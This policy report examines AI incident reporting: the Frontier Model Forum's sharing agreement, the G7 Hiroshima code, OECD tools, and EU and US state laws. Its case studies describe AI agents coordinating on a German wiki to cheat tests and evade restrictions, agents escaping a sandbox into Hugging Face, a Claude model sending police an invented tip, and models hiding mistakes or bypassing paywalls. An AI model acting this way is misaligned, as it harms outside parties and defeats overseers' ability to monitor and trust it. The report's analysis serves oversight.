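The Forum announced on 28 March 2025 that all its members had signed the agreement. In *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum said it had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. It restricted the exchange to members "at this stage". The membership had not changed by 4 June 2026, when the Forum's executive director testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In that testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) confirmed that all six companies are party to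 the agreement and called it voluntary.

### What the members agreed to share

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) or poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who might be behind them and how they work;
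- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or acting autonomously.

The information must also be unique to frontier AI, and the Forum limits the exchange to key risks to national security and public safety. These conditions exclude many incidents, probably including the one in Lyon, although "intended functionality" on its own could cover an assistant that gives doses in the wrong unit. The fault in Lyon lay in a unit converter, which any medical software might contain, and two overdoses at one hospital are very different from the weapons and cyberattacks that concern the Forum.

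The invented Osaka accident fits better, because the agent ignored its limits and shut down part of a water supply. The Forum lists "model autonomy" as an example of a capability of concern. If the agent's developer were a member, it could warn five competitors that a model had begun to ignore pressure limits. The developer would not have to mention that a patient had died, because the agreement covers the capability and not the accident that revealed it.

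### How a notice passes between firms

The Forum tried out information sharing before the agreement existed. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

The Forum has since outlined how sharing works under the agreement. A member that discovers something in one of the three categories decides whether to share it. If it does, it sends the information through a confidential channel that the Forum set up, aiming to reach the teams that build defences against that kind of risk. Recipients may use the information only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, including better safeguards, safety tests, threat detection and plans for responding to incidents.

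Warning a government or a customer is not one of the nine. A company that received a notice about a competitor's model might therefore not be free to pass it to a health ministry, although the company that sent the notice could presumably still use its own information as it liked. The full agreement may contain exceptions, but it is not public. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the members would enforce it. The Forum's public descriptions also do not specify whether every notice goes to all six companies or how quickly it must arrive. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside review of AI companies, says that "details on implementation and use are unclear."

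In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum reported that members had used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, among other things. The Forum had also used it to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May it added that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". This is plausible, because a jailbreak that works on one chatbot may well work on another. But the Forum did not say how many notices members had shared or give an example of an improvement, and it depends on the companies whose cooperation it was praising.

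Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) gives the most specific account of the agreement in use. Citing unnamed sources, it reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, and the companies were looking for attempts that broke their terms of service. Meserole argued that this is a security problem because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. It is also a commercial problem, so this case gives little evidence of whether companies would share information that embarrassed them.

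Members also contact each other outside the Forum. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of an Anthropic model, and Amazon notified Anthropic directly (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), does not mention the Forum. A direct warning makes sense when only one company can repair the flaw, but the Forum's channel is more useful when several companies may have the same weakness.

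### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its paper of 12 May 2026, the Forum complained that people often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. It defined them as follows:

- Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It is generally voluntary, runs in several directions and depends on trust.
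- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body that a qualifying event has occurred. It runs in one direction, and usually a law or an order requires it, though a company can also report voluntarily.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it.

In the Lyon case, the developer responded to the incident by withdrawing the update. Notifying the French authority responsible for such cases would count as reporting the incident, and later discussing unit errors with other developers would count as sharing information.

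The Forum classified its own agreement as information sharing. It presented the distinction between information sharing and incident reporting at a workshop on 14 May, and stated in the slides that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". NIST (2026) published the slides under the same title as the paper.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incident reporting more broadly than the Forum does. Users and victims can report too, and the recipient can be any institution with responsibility for or oversight over AI products. The parents in Lyon could use such a system. They mostly fall outside the Forum's description, in which reports typically go from industry to an authority.

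The G7 did not separate sharing from reporting in the heading of Action 4. As the Forum uses the terms, however, a company that tells a competitor about an accident has shared information but not reported an incident, because reports go to an authority. Reporting also needs a designated recipient and a defined trigger, and the G7 supplied neither. Joining the Forum does not fill those gaps, but a developer could fill them by following a national law or choosing an authority itself.

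By the Forum's definitions, Anthropic answered a question about incidents by citing an arrangement for sharing information about risks. The OECD's wording made this easier because item 4f covered whether companies share information about incidents, not whether they notify an authority.

### Whether membership satisfies Action 4

The best argument for counting Forum membership toward Action 4 is that the action recommends that developers "establish or join mechanisms" for shared standards, tools and best practices. The Forum is plainly such a mechanism. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on subjects such as safety testing and the security of AI agents. A company could meet this recommendation through that work without signing the 2025 agreement.

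The agreement helps with other parts of Action 4, some more than others.

| What the G7 recommends in Action 4 | What Forum membership provides |
|---|---|
| Sharing evaluation reports | Only findings that reveal a covered flaw or capability |
| Sharing security and safety risks | Partly, for risks to national security and public safety |
| Sharing dangerous capabilities | Yes, among members |
| Sharing attempts to circumvent safeguards | Yes, among members |
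| Reporting incidents | No |
| Joining mechanisms for standards and best practices | Yes |
| Sharing with public authorities | Not through the agreement so far |
| Sharing with civil society and academia | Not through the agreement so far |
| Reporting to the public | General guidance, but not the notices themselves |

The largest gap in the agreement is that it doesn't include governments. The Forum's founding mandate includes exchanges with governments and other stakeholders, and the Forum calls the pilot among its six members a first step. In February 2026 it planned to extend sharing to other frontier AI companies next, then set up channels to governments and others "as needed". In May it was still working to "explore appropriate information sharing with government partners".

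Members can talk to governments on their own. According to Meserole, many developers already have voluntary channels to the US government. These channels are separate from the agreement, so a company that wants credit for them should describe them separately to the OECD. Canadian or Japanese officials receive nothing through them unless the US government passes the information on.

The Forum defends the agreement's narrow scope by arguing that well-defined categories bring together the specialists who can fix a problem and spare them many irrelevant messages. That is sensible for a channel between security teams, but a member could share everything the agreement covers and still not disclose discrimination, wrong medical advice and most of the other harms in the OECD's definition of an AI incident.

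Because the exchange is closed, outsiders can also learn little about a company's conduct from its membership. A company that sends a notice every week and one that has never sent any can give the OECD the same answer. Citing membership therefore answers a question about mechanisms well, but only partially answers item 4e, on sharing information about vulnerabilities and risks. It is a weak answer to 4f unless the company also describes what it does when something has gone wrong.

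### Why the Forum keeps the exchange closed

The Forum considers some of its material too sensitive to release because attackers could use it. In March 2025 it proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: those to make public, those to share only with trusted experts, and those the developer should keep private. Members also want to protect their intellectual property.

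The remaining reasons are legal. Competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other, and export control law restricts the transfer of certain technology to foreigners. The Forum says its arrangements comply with antitrust rules, but Meserole told the subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what security information they can share under both laws. He also asked for clarity on when sensitive information that a company volunteers to a government agency might become public. Without that clarity, a cautious lawyer would advise a company to send the agency as little as possible.

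The Forum also worries about laws that require formal notices, because a company "will rationally limit" what it tells its peers if describing a problem to them triggers a reporting duty. For similar reasons, the Forum wants governments to define reportable incidents precisely and thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and minor incidents.

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends instead that governments require developers to report near misses. It argues that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and public disclosures, including those by AI companies, affected firms and government evaluators. To address the fear of penalties, GovAI proposes piloting "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage candid, early reports. It also wants governments to ensure that lessons reach the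 whole industry.

GovAI's argument is stronger on sharing with governments. The Forum is probably right that frightened companies share less, but a safe harbour addresses that fear directly. If reporting near misses is voluntary, authorities hear about them only when a company chooses to tell them. The Forum's members also have an interest in narrow duties, because they would have to comply with broader ones.

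The reasons for secrecy would not prevent the Forum from publishing how many notices members exchange in each category, or an account of a flaw that everyone has since repaired. It has already published one tool that could help outsiders. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks that could assist cyberattacks, and is open for comment until 21 December 2026. Assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A developer and a government that both adopted the scale could agree on how serious such a jailbreak is, even if the developer had told only its competitors how it works.

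## Two incidents of 2026 tested against the code

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had to decide whom to tell after their models acted on other people's websites. OpenAI's agents filled a German programming wiki with messages to one another, and an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder. Both companies report to the OECD on how they follow the Hiroshima code. In both cases the company's own system misbehaved, whereas the real events OpenAI linked to in its 2025 report involved outsiders misusing its models.

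### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

DseWiki, a site for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to it, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. The agents used the pages as a message board to exchange answers to tasks and advice on evading restrictions.

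- Event: May and June 2026. The public catalogue entry AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* gives the date as 24 May.
- Discovery by OpenAI: some weeks before 5 September, so probably in August. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) adds that officials kept it quiet while executives dealt with another case. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform.
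- Notice to those affected: Reuters mentions none.
- Notice to an authority: no date or country is known. On 5 September OpenAI said it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide on these issues", which does not establish that it had told any of them about the wiki.
- Public disclosure: 4 September, by a group of outside researchers. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day, after Reuters had reported on it.

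OpenAI disputed the word "hacking" and said it had not reviewed the researchers' report before publication, according to the AI Incident Database. The objection to "hacking" has some force because the public could edit the wiki, but an owner who invites edits has hardly agreed to host thousands of messages between machines.

A moderator at the wiki was deleting pages while the agents were still writing them. Like the nurses in Lyon, the moderator saw the effects of the fault before the developer knew of it, and probably had no way to tell whose system was responsible. OpenAI referred to "wiki sites", but Reuters describes only the German one, so the operators of any others may still not know what happened.

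### Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page about an unsolved murder had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to use forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

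- Event: 18 July 2026.
- Discovery by Anthropic: no date in the press accounts.
- Notice to those affected: 7 October, when Anthropic told the police, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).
- Notice to an authority: Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved federal, state and local agencies, and notified each agency. The Associated Press does not date the briefing or mention any foreign government.
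- Public disclosure: 9 October, in a report on Anthropic's website.

The police then found the tip in the website's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. The police nevertheless called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny describes the delay as two months, but 81 days passed between the tip and the notice, which is closer to three.

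Without the date of discovery, an outsider cannot tell what went wrong in those 81 days. If Anthropic noticed the tip in July, it delayed telling the police. If it noticed in October, it told the police promptly, but its monitoring had missed the tip for weeks. The G7 code covers slow reporting in Action 4 and poor monitoring in Action 2.

In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also exploited software flaws on outside servers, worked around restrictions to reach paid data, and submitted forms on another government website without stopping first. Anthropic classed most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which a model that cannot finish a task works around a restriction instead of giving up. The murder tip looks like an exception, because no instruction forbade it. Anthropic said it was changing its training, and it switched off live internet access for all internal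 evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Incident or hazard

The wiki episode is an AI incident by the OECD's definition, though probably not a serious one. The definition includes harm to property or to a community, and the agents swamped someone else's site.

The OECD's news monitor has at least three records of the episode, with machine-written explanations that don't represent the OECD's official views. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) classifies the episode as an incident "rather than a hazard" because of harm to property and communities. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines it with the attack on Hugging Face and cites disruption of "a critical online infrastructure". That description is hard to accept because the wiki had been getting two edits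 a year.

The facts in these records are less reliable than the label. One puts the start of the episode in May 2023, and another, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), puts it in spring 2024. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) gives the right year but the wrong site, saying that the agents hacked Wikipedia in Germany. A ministry relying on these sources could search for the wrong site in the wrong year. OpenAI could have prevented that by publishing one dated paragraph in August.

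The Philadelphia tip is better classed as a hazard, because it could plausibly have caused harm but nobody has identified any. A detective might have spent days on it, or questioned an innocent person who lived on the street in question. The OECD's definition includes psychological harm, and the police stressed that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", but the tip could distress relatives only if they knew about it, and the police did not know about it until October.

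Some of the other actions in Anthropic's report may well be incidents. If a model obtained paid data without paying, the seller lost money, and the OECD counts financial loss as harm to property. Anthropic's single disclosure therefore probably mixes incidents and hazards. This is sensible because other developers can learn as much from a false tip that went to spam as from one a detective read.

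### Which words of Action 4 apply

The wiki incident falls under the word "incidents" in the heading of Action 4. Of the four kinds of information the G7 lists there, it fits safety and security risks best. It also reasonably fits unintended dangerous capabilities, since other developers would want to know that a swarm of agents had begun to coordinate on a public site.

The item on attempts to circumvent safeguards covers only attempts by "AI actors", meaning people and organisations, although it sounds like an even closer match. On DseWiki the agents evaded restrictions themselves, and OpenAI describes what they did as misalignment, the industry's term for behaviour a developer did not intend. A company could therefore argue, rather perversely, that this item did not apply because no human had attempted to circumvent the safeguards.

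According to Reuters, the agents used the wiki to cheat during tests. If so, some of OpenAI's test results may have been wrong, and anyone who had received an evaluation report based on them needed a correction. Action 4 asks developers to share such reports but does not mention correcting them.

The false tip also came from a test, so Anthropic could share it as an evaluation finding or as a safety risk. It does not show a dangerous capability, because filling in a web form takes very little skill. The G7 did not specify whether "incident" in the heading covers near misses, so whether the tip counts as one depends on whether the developer includes them.

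Both events happened during testing, which Action 4 covers, whereas Action 2 applies only after deployment. Haiku 4.5 was already on the market when it sent the tip, but Anthropic was using it internally. The G7 does not explain how to treat a released model that its maker is testing.

### Who should have heard, and when

The G7 named only broad groups of recipients, such as industry, civil society and relevant public authorities, so the best guide for a company is to tell those who could have used the information. For the wiki, the operator came first, because they could lock the site and clean it up. German authorities had an interest because the site was German, and American authorities because OpenAI is an American company. Other developers that gave agents access to the live internet during tests also needed to know. Germany and the United States both belong to the G7, so a warning from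 American to German authorities would have been the kind of exchange an incident pool is for.

OpenAI could also have sent a notice through the Frontier Model Forum's confidential channel. That would have counted as sharing information under Action 4, at least with other developers, but it would not have informed the wiki's operator.

A warning about DseWiki in August might have helped Anthropic check its own tests sooner. But the Hugging Face breach was public by then, so every developer already had reason to worry about models with internet access. The false tip dates from July, so the warning would have come too late to prevent it.

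In Philadelphia the affected party was a public authority, so one message informed both the affected party and the authorities. Anthropic also briefed the White House, which is more than the G7 clearly asks. But the Associated Press account mentions only American authorities. A Canadian police force with a similar tip form would have learned of the problem from the public report.

The G7 set no deadline, but a few days after discovery seems reasonable for a simple case. Anthropic told the public two days after it told the police. OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks when the researchers published, and it is unclear when the company would have spoken publicly if they hadn't.

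### Whether silence would have breached the code

Staying silent about either incident would probably not have breached the code, because developers only have to "work towards" reporting incidents and to tell authorities "as appropriate".

Under the wording of Action 4, OpenAI can answer the objection that it was working against reporting during the weeks it kept a known incident quiet. It could reply that it was working on better disclosure rules, as it announced on 5 September. That reply would be enough even if OpenAI started work on the rules only because the story was about to come out.

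OpenAI's conduct would not have broken the OECD's rule that companies must act consistently with their reports, either. In 2025 OpenAI told the OECD that it contacts business customers, makes legal disclosures "where required" and "occasionally" publishes posts about incidents. DseWiki was presumably not a customer, and a company that publishes occasionally can leave out any particular case. As for legal and similar duties, The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed has deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but that the wiki incident does not fit neatly into either category.

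OpenAI's explanation was that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment. It wrote on X that it was "past time" to define when and how to share such incidents, Gizmodo reported. It did not immediately answer when Reuters asked why it had waited. The explanation is accurate but incomplete, because a company does not need an industry standard to write to a website's owner. It also reflects poorly on Action 4. G7 governments had been asking for incident reports since 2023, and OpenAI had told the OECD in writing how it shares them, yet it still saw no clear standard to follow.

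Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events" and that voluntary disclosure has its limits. He wants legislators to expand those laws. The two cases partly support his view, because Anthropic volunteered its findings, including embarrassing ones, but chose when to disclose them.

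### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

OpenAI kept its promise quickly. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, 11 days after announcing it, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, the process works like this:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it.
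2. The case goes onto one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations take longer and will generally involve complex cases with third parties.
3. OpenAI may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating. Security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details.
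4. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case, but whom reviewers overrule, can take it to senior leadership.

OpenAI's framework is much more definite than Action 4. It sets deadlines and makes the public the recipient, and OpenAI says it will lean towards transparency when a case's significance is uncertain. The wiki episode would still have tested the framework's weakest points. It involved a third party's site, so it would probably have gone onto the slow track, for which Fried and Sabin give no number of days. The right to appeal to senior leadership would not have helped much because, according to Reuters reporting summarised by The Next Web, the leadership already knew.

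The wiki is not among the six cases that Fried and Sabin list. In the most similar case, models used an internal OpenAI software repository as a message board between training runs that were supposed to be separate. In others, models hid mistakes, invented missing data or uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user.

The earliest of the six happened in October 2025, but OpenAI says it observed all of them in the last six months. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice the first. A deadline of six business days doesn't help during that time, because nobody has flagged the case yet.

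Fried and Sabin mention regulators only as one of the groups with which OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria for disclosure, along with other developers, researchers and standards bodies. The deadlines are for publication, and OpenAI covers external reporting of "critical safety incidents" in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Publication may serve most governments better than confidential reporting. For example, a health ministry in Ottawa can read a public notice within days, but it would see a confidential report to Washington only if American officials passed it on.

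Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily and hoped to inform shared standards and regulation. Chen attributed the incidents both to inadequate security controls and to models improving faster than OpenAI had expected. Many security experts put more weight on the controls and said, to Axios or elsewhere, that basic measures could have prevented many such incidents. If they are right, a report would help other developers most by identifying which control was missing.

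### What the 2026 OECD reports could have carried

The OECD published the latest reports from both companies on 2 October 2026. OpenAI had already acknowledged the wiki episode by then, but the Philadelphia police did not hear about the tip until 7 October.

The OECD lists Anthropic's report under the second quarter, which ended 18 days before the model sent the tip. If Anthropic filed the report in that quarter, it cannot cover the tip. The OECD lists no later report from the company.

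The OECD lists OpenAI's report under the third quarter, when officials probably learned about the wiki. It does not give the day of filing, so the list does not show whether the report mentions the episode. The OECD had asked companies to report by 1 September if they wanted to be included in its next analysis. If OpenAI met that date, it filed while it was still keeping the episode secret, and a mention would be surprising. If it filed after 16 September, when the episode and its new framework were both public, it could have linked to the framework and described the episode in a sentence or two.

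The questionnaire would not have required either company to disclose its incident. OpenAI could answer the questions about interacting agents and limits on agents truthfully and in detail without mentioning that its agents had interacted on a third party's website. Anthropic could describe its instructions to models under test without mentioning one model's message to the police.

The OECD could ask either company for an additional submission. Otherwise, Anthropic's next report is due by the end of June 2027, more than 11 months after the false tip.

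## Where governments and the OECD do collect AI incidents

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. Standards are clearer for deaths, serious injuries and crippled infrastructure. Companies face reporting deadlines in the European Union and California, and New York's will apply from January 2027. Japan, which launched the Hiroshima process, relies on requests to companies. The OECD has a format for incident reports and a public monitor of incidents, but developers don't have to use either.

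### The OECD's format for incident reports

The OECD published its common format for incident reports in February 2025, the month it opened the Hiroshima questionnaire. Its staff started from four existing schemes: the OECD's own system for classifying AI, its portal of product recalls, its news monitor and the independent AI Incident Database. From the 88 criteria in these schemes they kept 10 that appear in at least three of the four, and added 19 to fill gaps. The OECD made seven of the 29 mandatory:

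- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system relates to it, for example as its direct cause or a contributing factor;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

The date, the country, the developer's name and the name and version of the system are all optional. Someone could file a complete report on the dosing errors in Lyon without mentioning France, 3 March or version 4.1, the facts a health ministry in Canada would need most. The OECD wanted anyone to be able to report, including a nurse who may not know which version the hospital runs. Developers do know the version, and the OECD lets authorities make more criteria mandatory.

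The format fills several gaps in Action 4. Its severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster", so it covers near misses. Submitters can identify themselves as users or affected people as well as developers or officials, so the parents in Lyon could use it. Developers can add what they did to stop the harm and how to reproduce the incident. Instructions for reproducing an incident could help an attacker, and the OECD does not say who should have access to them. The format is a list of data fields, so it sets no deadline and requires nobody to report.

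The format is barely linked to the reports that companies file under the Hiroshima code. In its conclusion, the OECD says that the format's alignment with other mechanisms, such as the code's reporting framework, still needed study. Even after the 2026 revision, the questionnaire does not require submitters to use the format.

### A monitor built from the news

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is the closest thing to an international collection of incidents, but governments and companies do not supply its contents. It works from a commercial news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. According to the OECD's description of its method, software handles each day's news as follows:

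1. It retrieves events that the news service has tagged with AI-related terms, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that look unrelated to incidents or hazards, and a larger one checks the rest against the OECD's definitions.
3. The models then classify the individual articles. If most articles about an event point to a hazard, the event becomes a hazard, whatever its first label.
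4. Another model writes the title, summary, severity and other details from three articles.
5. The software compares the new event with the ten most similar records, and a model decides whether to merge them.

The OECD gives two different averages for AI incidents and hazards, about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. It does not independently verify the news reports behind these figures.

This method probably explains why the monitor has at least three records of the German wiki episode. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. The four-day limit works better for a brief event, such as a car crash, than for a story that comes out over several weeks. A model also writes the summary when the event first enters the monitor, so early mistakes can persist.

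The monitor's larger limitation is its dependence on journalists. OpenAI's silence about the wiki left the monitor with no record of the episode, because journalists had nothing to report until researchers exposed it. The OECD acknowledges that its records probably cover only a subset of all incidents. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the records into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. That share can rise because editors have become more interested in a subject, so designing policy from the records also requires caution.

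The OECD has long planned to let people submit incidents directly to its monitor, using its common format. In early 2025 it expected open submissions to test the format in practice, but in early December 2026 its website still described the submission process as "currently being developed". Open submissions would give developers somewhere to send a report under Action 4, although the monitor is public and so would not suit confidential details. The OECD also wants to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to the monitor.

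### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act sets two duties to report serious incidents, one for the most capable general-purpose models and one for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The first duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

It covers providers of models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55 of the Act, these companies must track and document serious incidents. They must also report relevant information about them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the Commission, and to national authorities as appropriate. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

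- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

"Without undue delay" is nearly as elastic as the wording of Action 4. The deadlines come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed. A signatory must send its first report within:

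- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

These periods start when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

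The code of practice also lists what to report, including the dates, the harm, the victims, the model, the chain of events and the cause. This list is much closer to the invented incident report from Lyon than to anything in the OECD questionnaire. The company should include any related patterns it has found, such as near misses. It should also look for incidents in the media and in research, and make it easy for users and downstream companies to report them.

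The EU's rules therefore contain six of the seven elements missing from Action 4: a definition, a threshold, deadlines, a set of required facts, a named recipient and confidentiality terms. The seventh is a duty on governments to pass reports on, and the EU's rules impose no such duty towards countries outside the EU. Article 78 of the Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have agreed on adequate confidentiality. The AI Office could then send a report to regulators in Canada or Japan, but it does not have to.

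Action 4 is still broader in other ways, because the EU's incident duty does not cover sharing evaluation results or informing academics, civil society and the public.

Article 73 sets both the reporting duty for high-risk systems and its deadlines. Providers will normally have at most 15 days to report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it occurred. The limit falls to ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. National authorities must notify the Commission immediately, so information will travel between governments inside the EU. Deployers, the companies that use high-risk systems, must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities, when they identify a serious incident.

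In July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay matters little for Lyon, because a dosing assistant is probably a medical device, and EU law already requires device manufacturers to report serious incidents. The French device authority would then learn about the overdoses, but perhaps not about the language model behind them.

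When the Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, it said one aim was to align with the OECD's format and monitor.

### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal law that requires AI developers in general to report incidents, but three states have passed such laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

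SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
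- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model's help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind requires no injury, so Californian officials could learn of some near misses. But the list excludes most of what Action 4 could cover. Two overdoses caused by a unit converter are neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control, so the developer in Lyon would not have to report them to California even if it had trained a frontier model.

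If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The provision does not specify the authority's nationality, so a developer whose AI agent was endangering dialysis patients in Osaka could reasonably conclude that the appropriate authority was Japanese.

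California's reporting form, which members of the public can also use, must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Apart from the description, this list has little in common with the OECD's seven mandatory criteria. The OECD makes the date optional but requires the type of harm, which California does not list separately. Neither requires the version number.

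The reports are exempt from California's public records law. After considering the risks to trade secrets and security, the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but foreign governments are not listed as recipients.

The public will get a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Even a short summary could give outsiders an official figure for incidents, which the OECD never asked companies for. The figure might be very small because California set a high threshold.

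New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days. Its law also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). All frontier developers must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must register with the state. New York has also exempted the reports from its public records law. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

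DIGIT, the office that receives reports, is part of New York's Department of Financial Services. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. New York is better prepared in these respects than the G7, which never appointed anyone to receive reports.

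The states do not automatically see one another's reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. This is practical because New York's receiving office is part of a financial regulator, and it would create a small shared pool of incident reports within one country.

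California still has to decide, among other things, how to "triage information about AI incidents", according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They also want the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of them now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, which gives the group close ties to both sides of the process. On 18 November, the Governor of California announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), so the state is expanding its regime.

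### Washington's attempts to replace state rules

Congress could still override these laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would suspend state AI rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes expectations for reporting serious incidents, according to the software vendor RadarFirst. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws. California and New York were still building their regimes in November, after both drafts had appeared.

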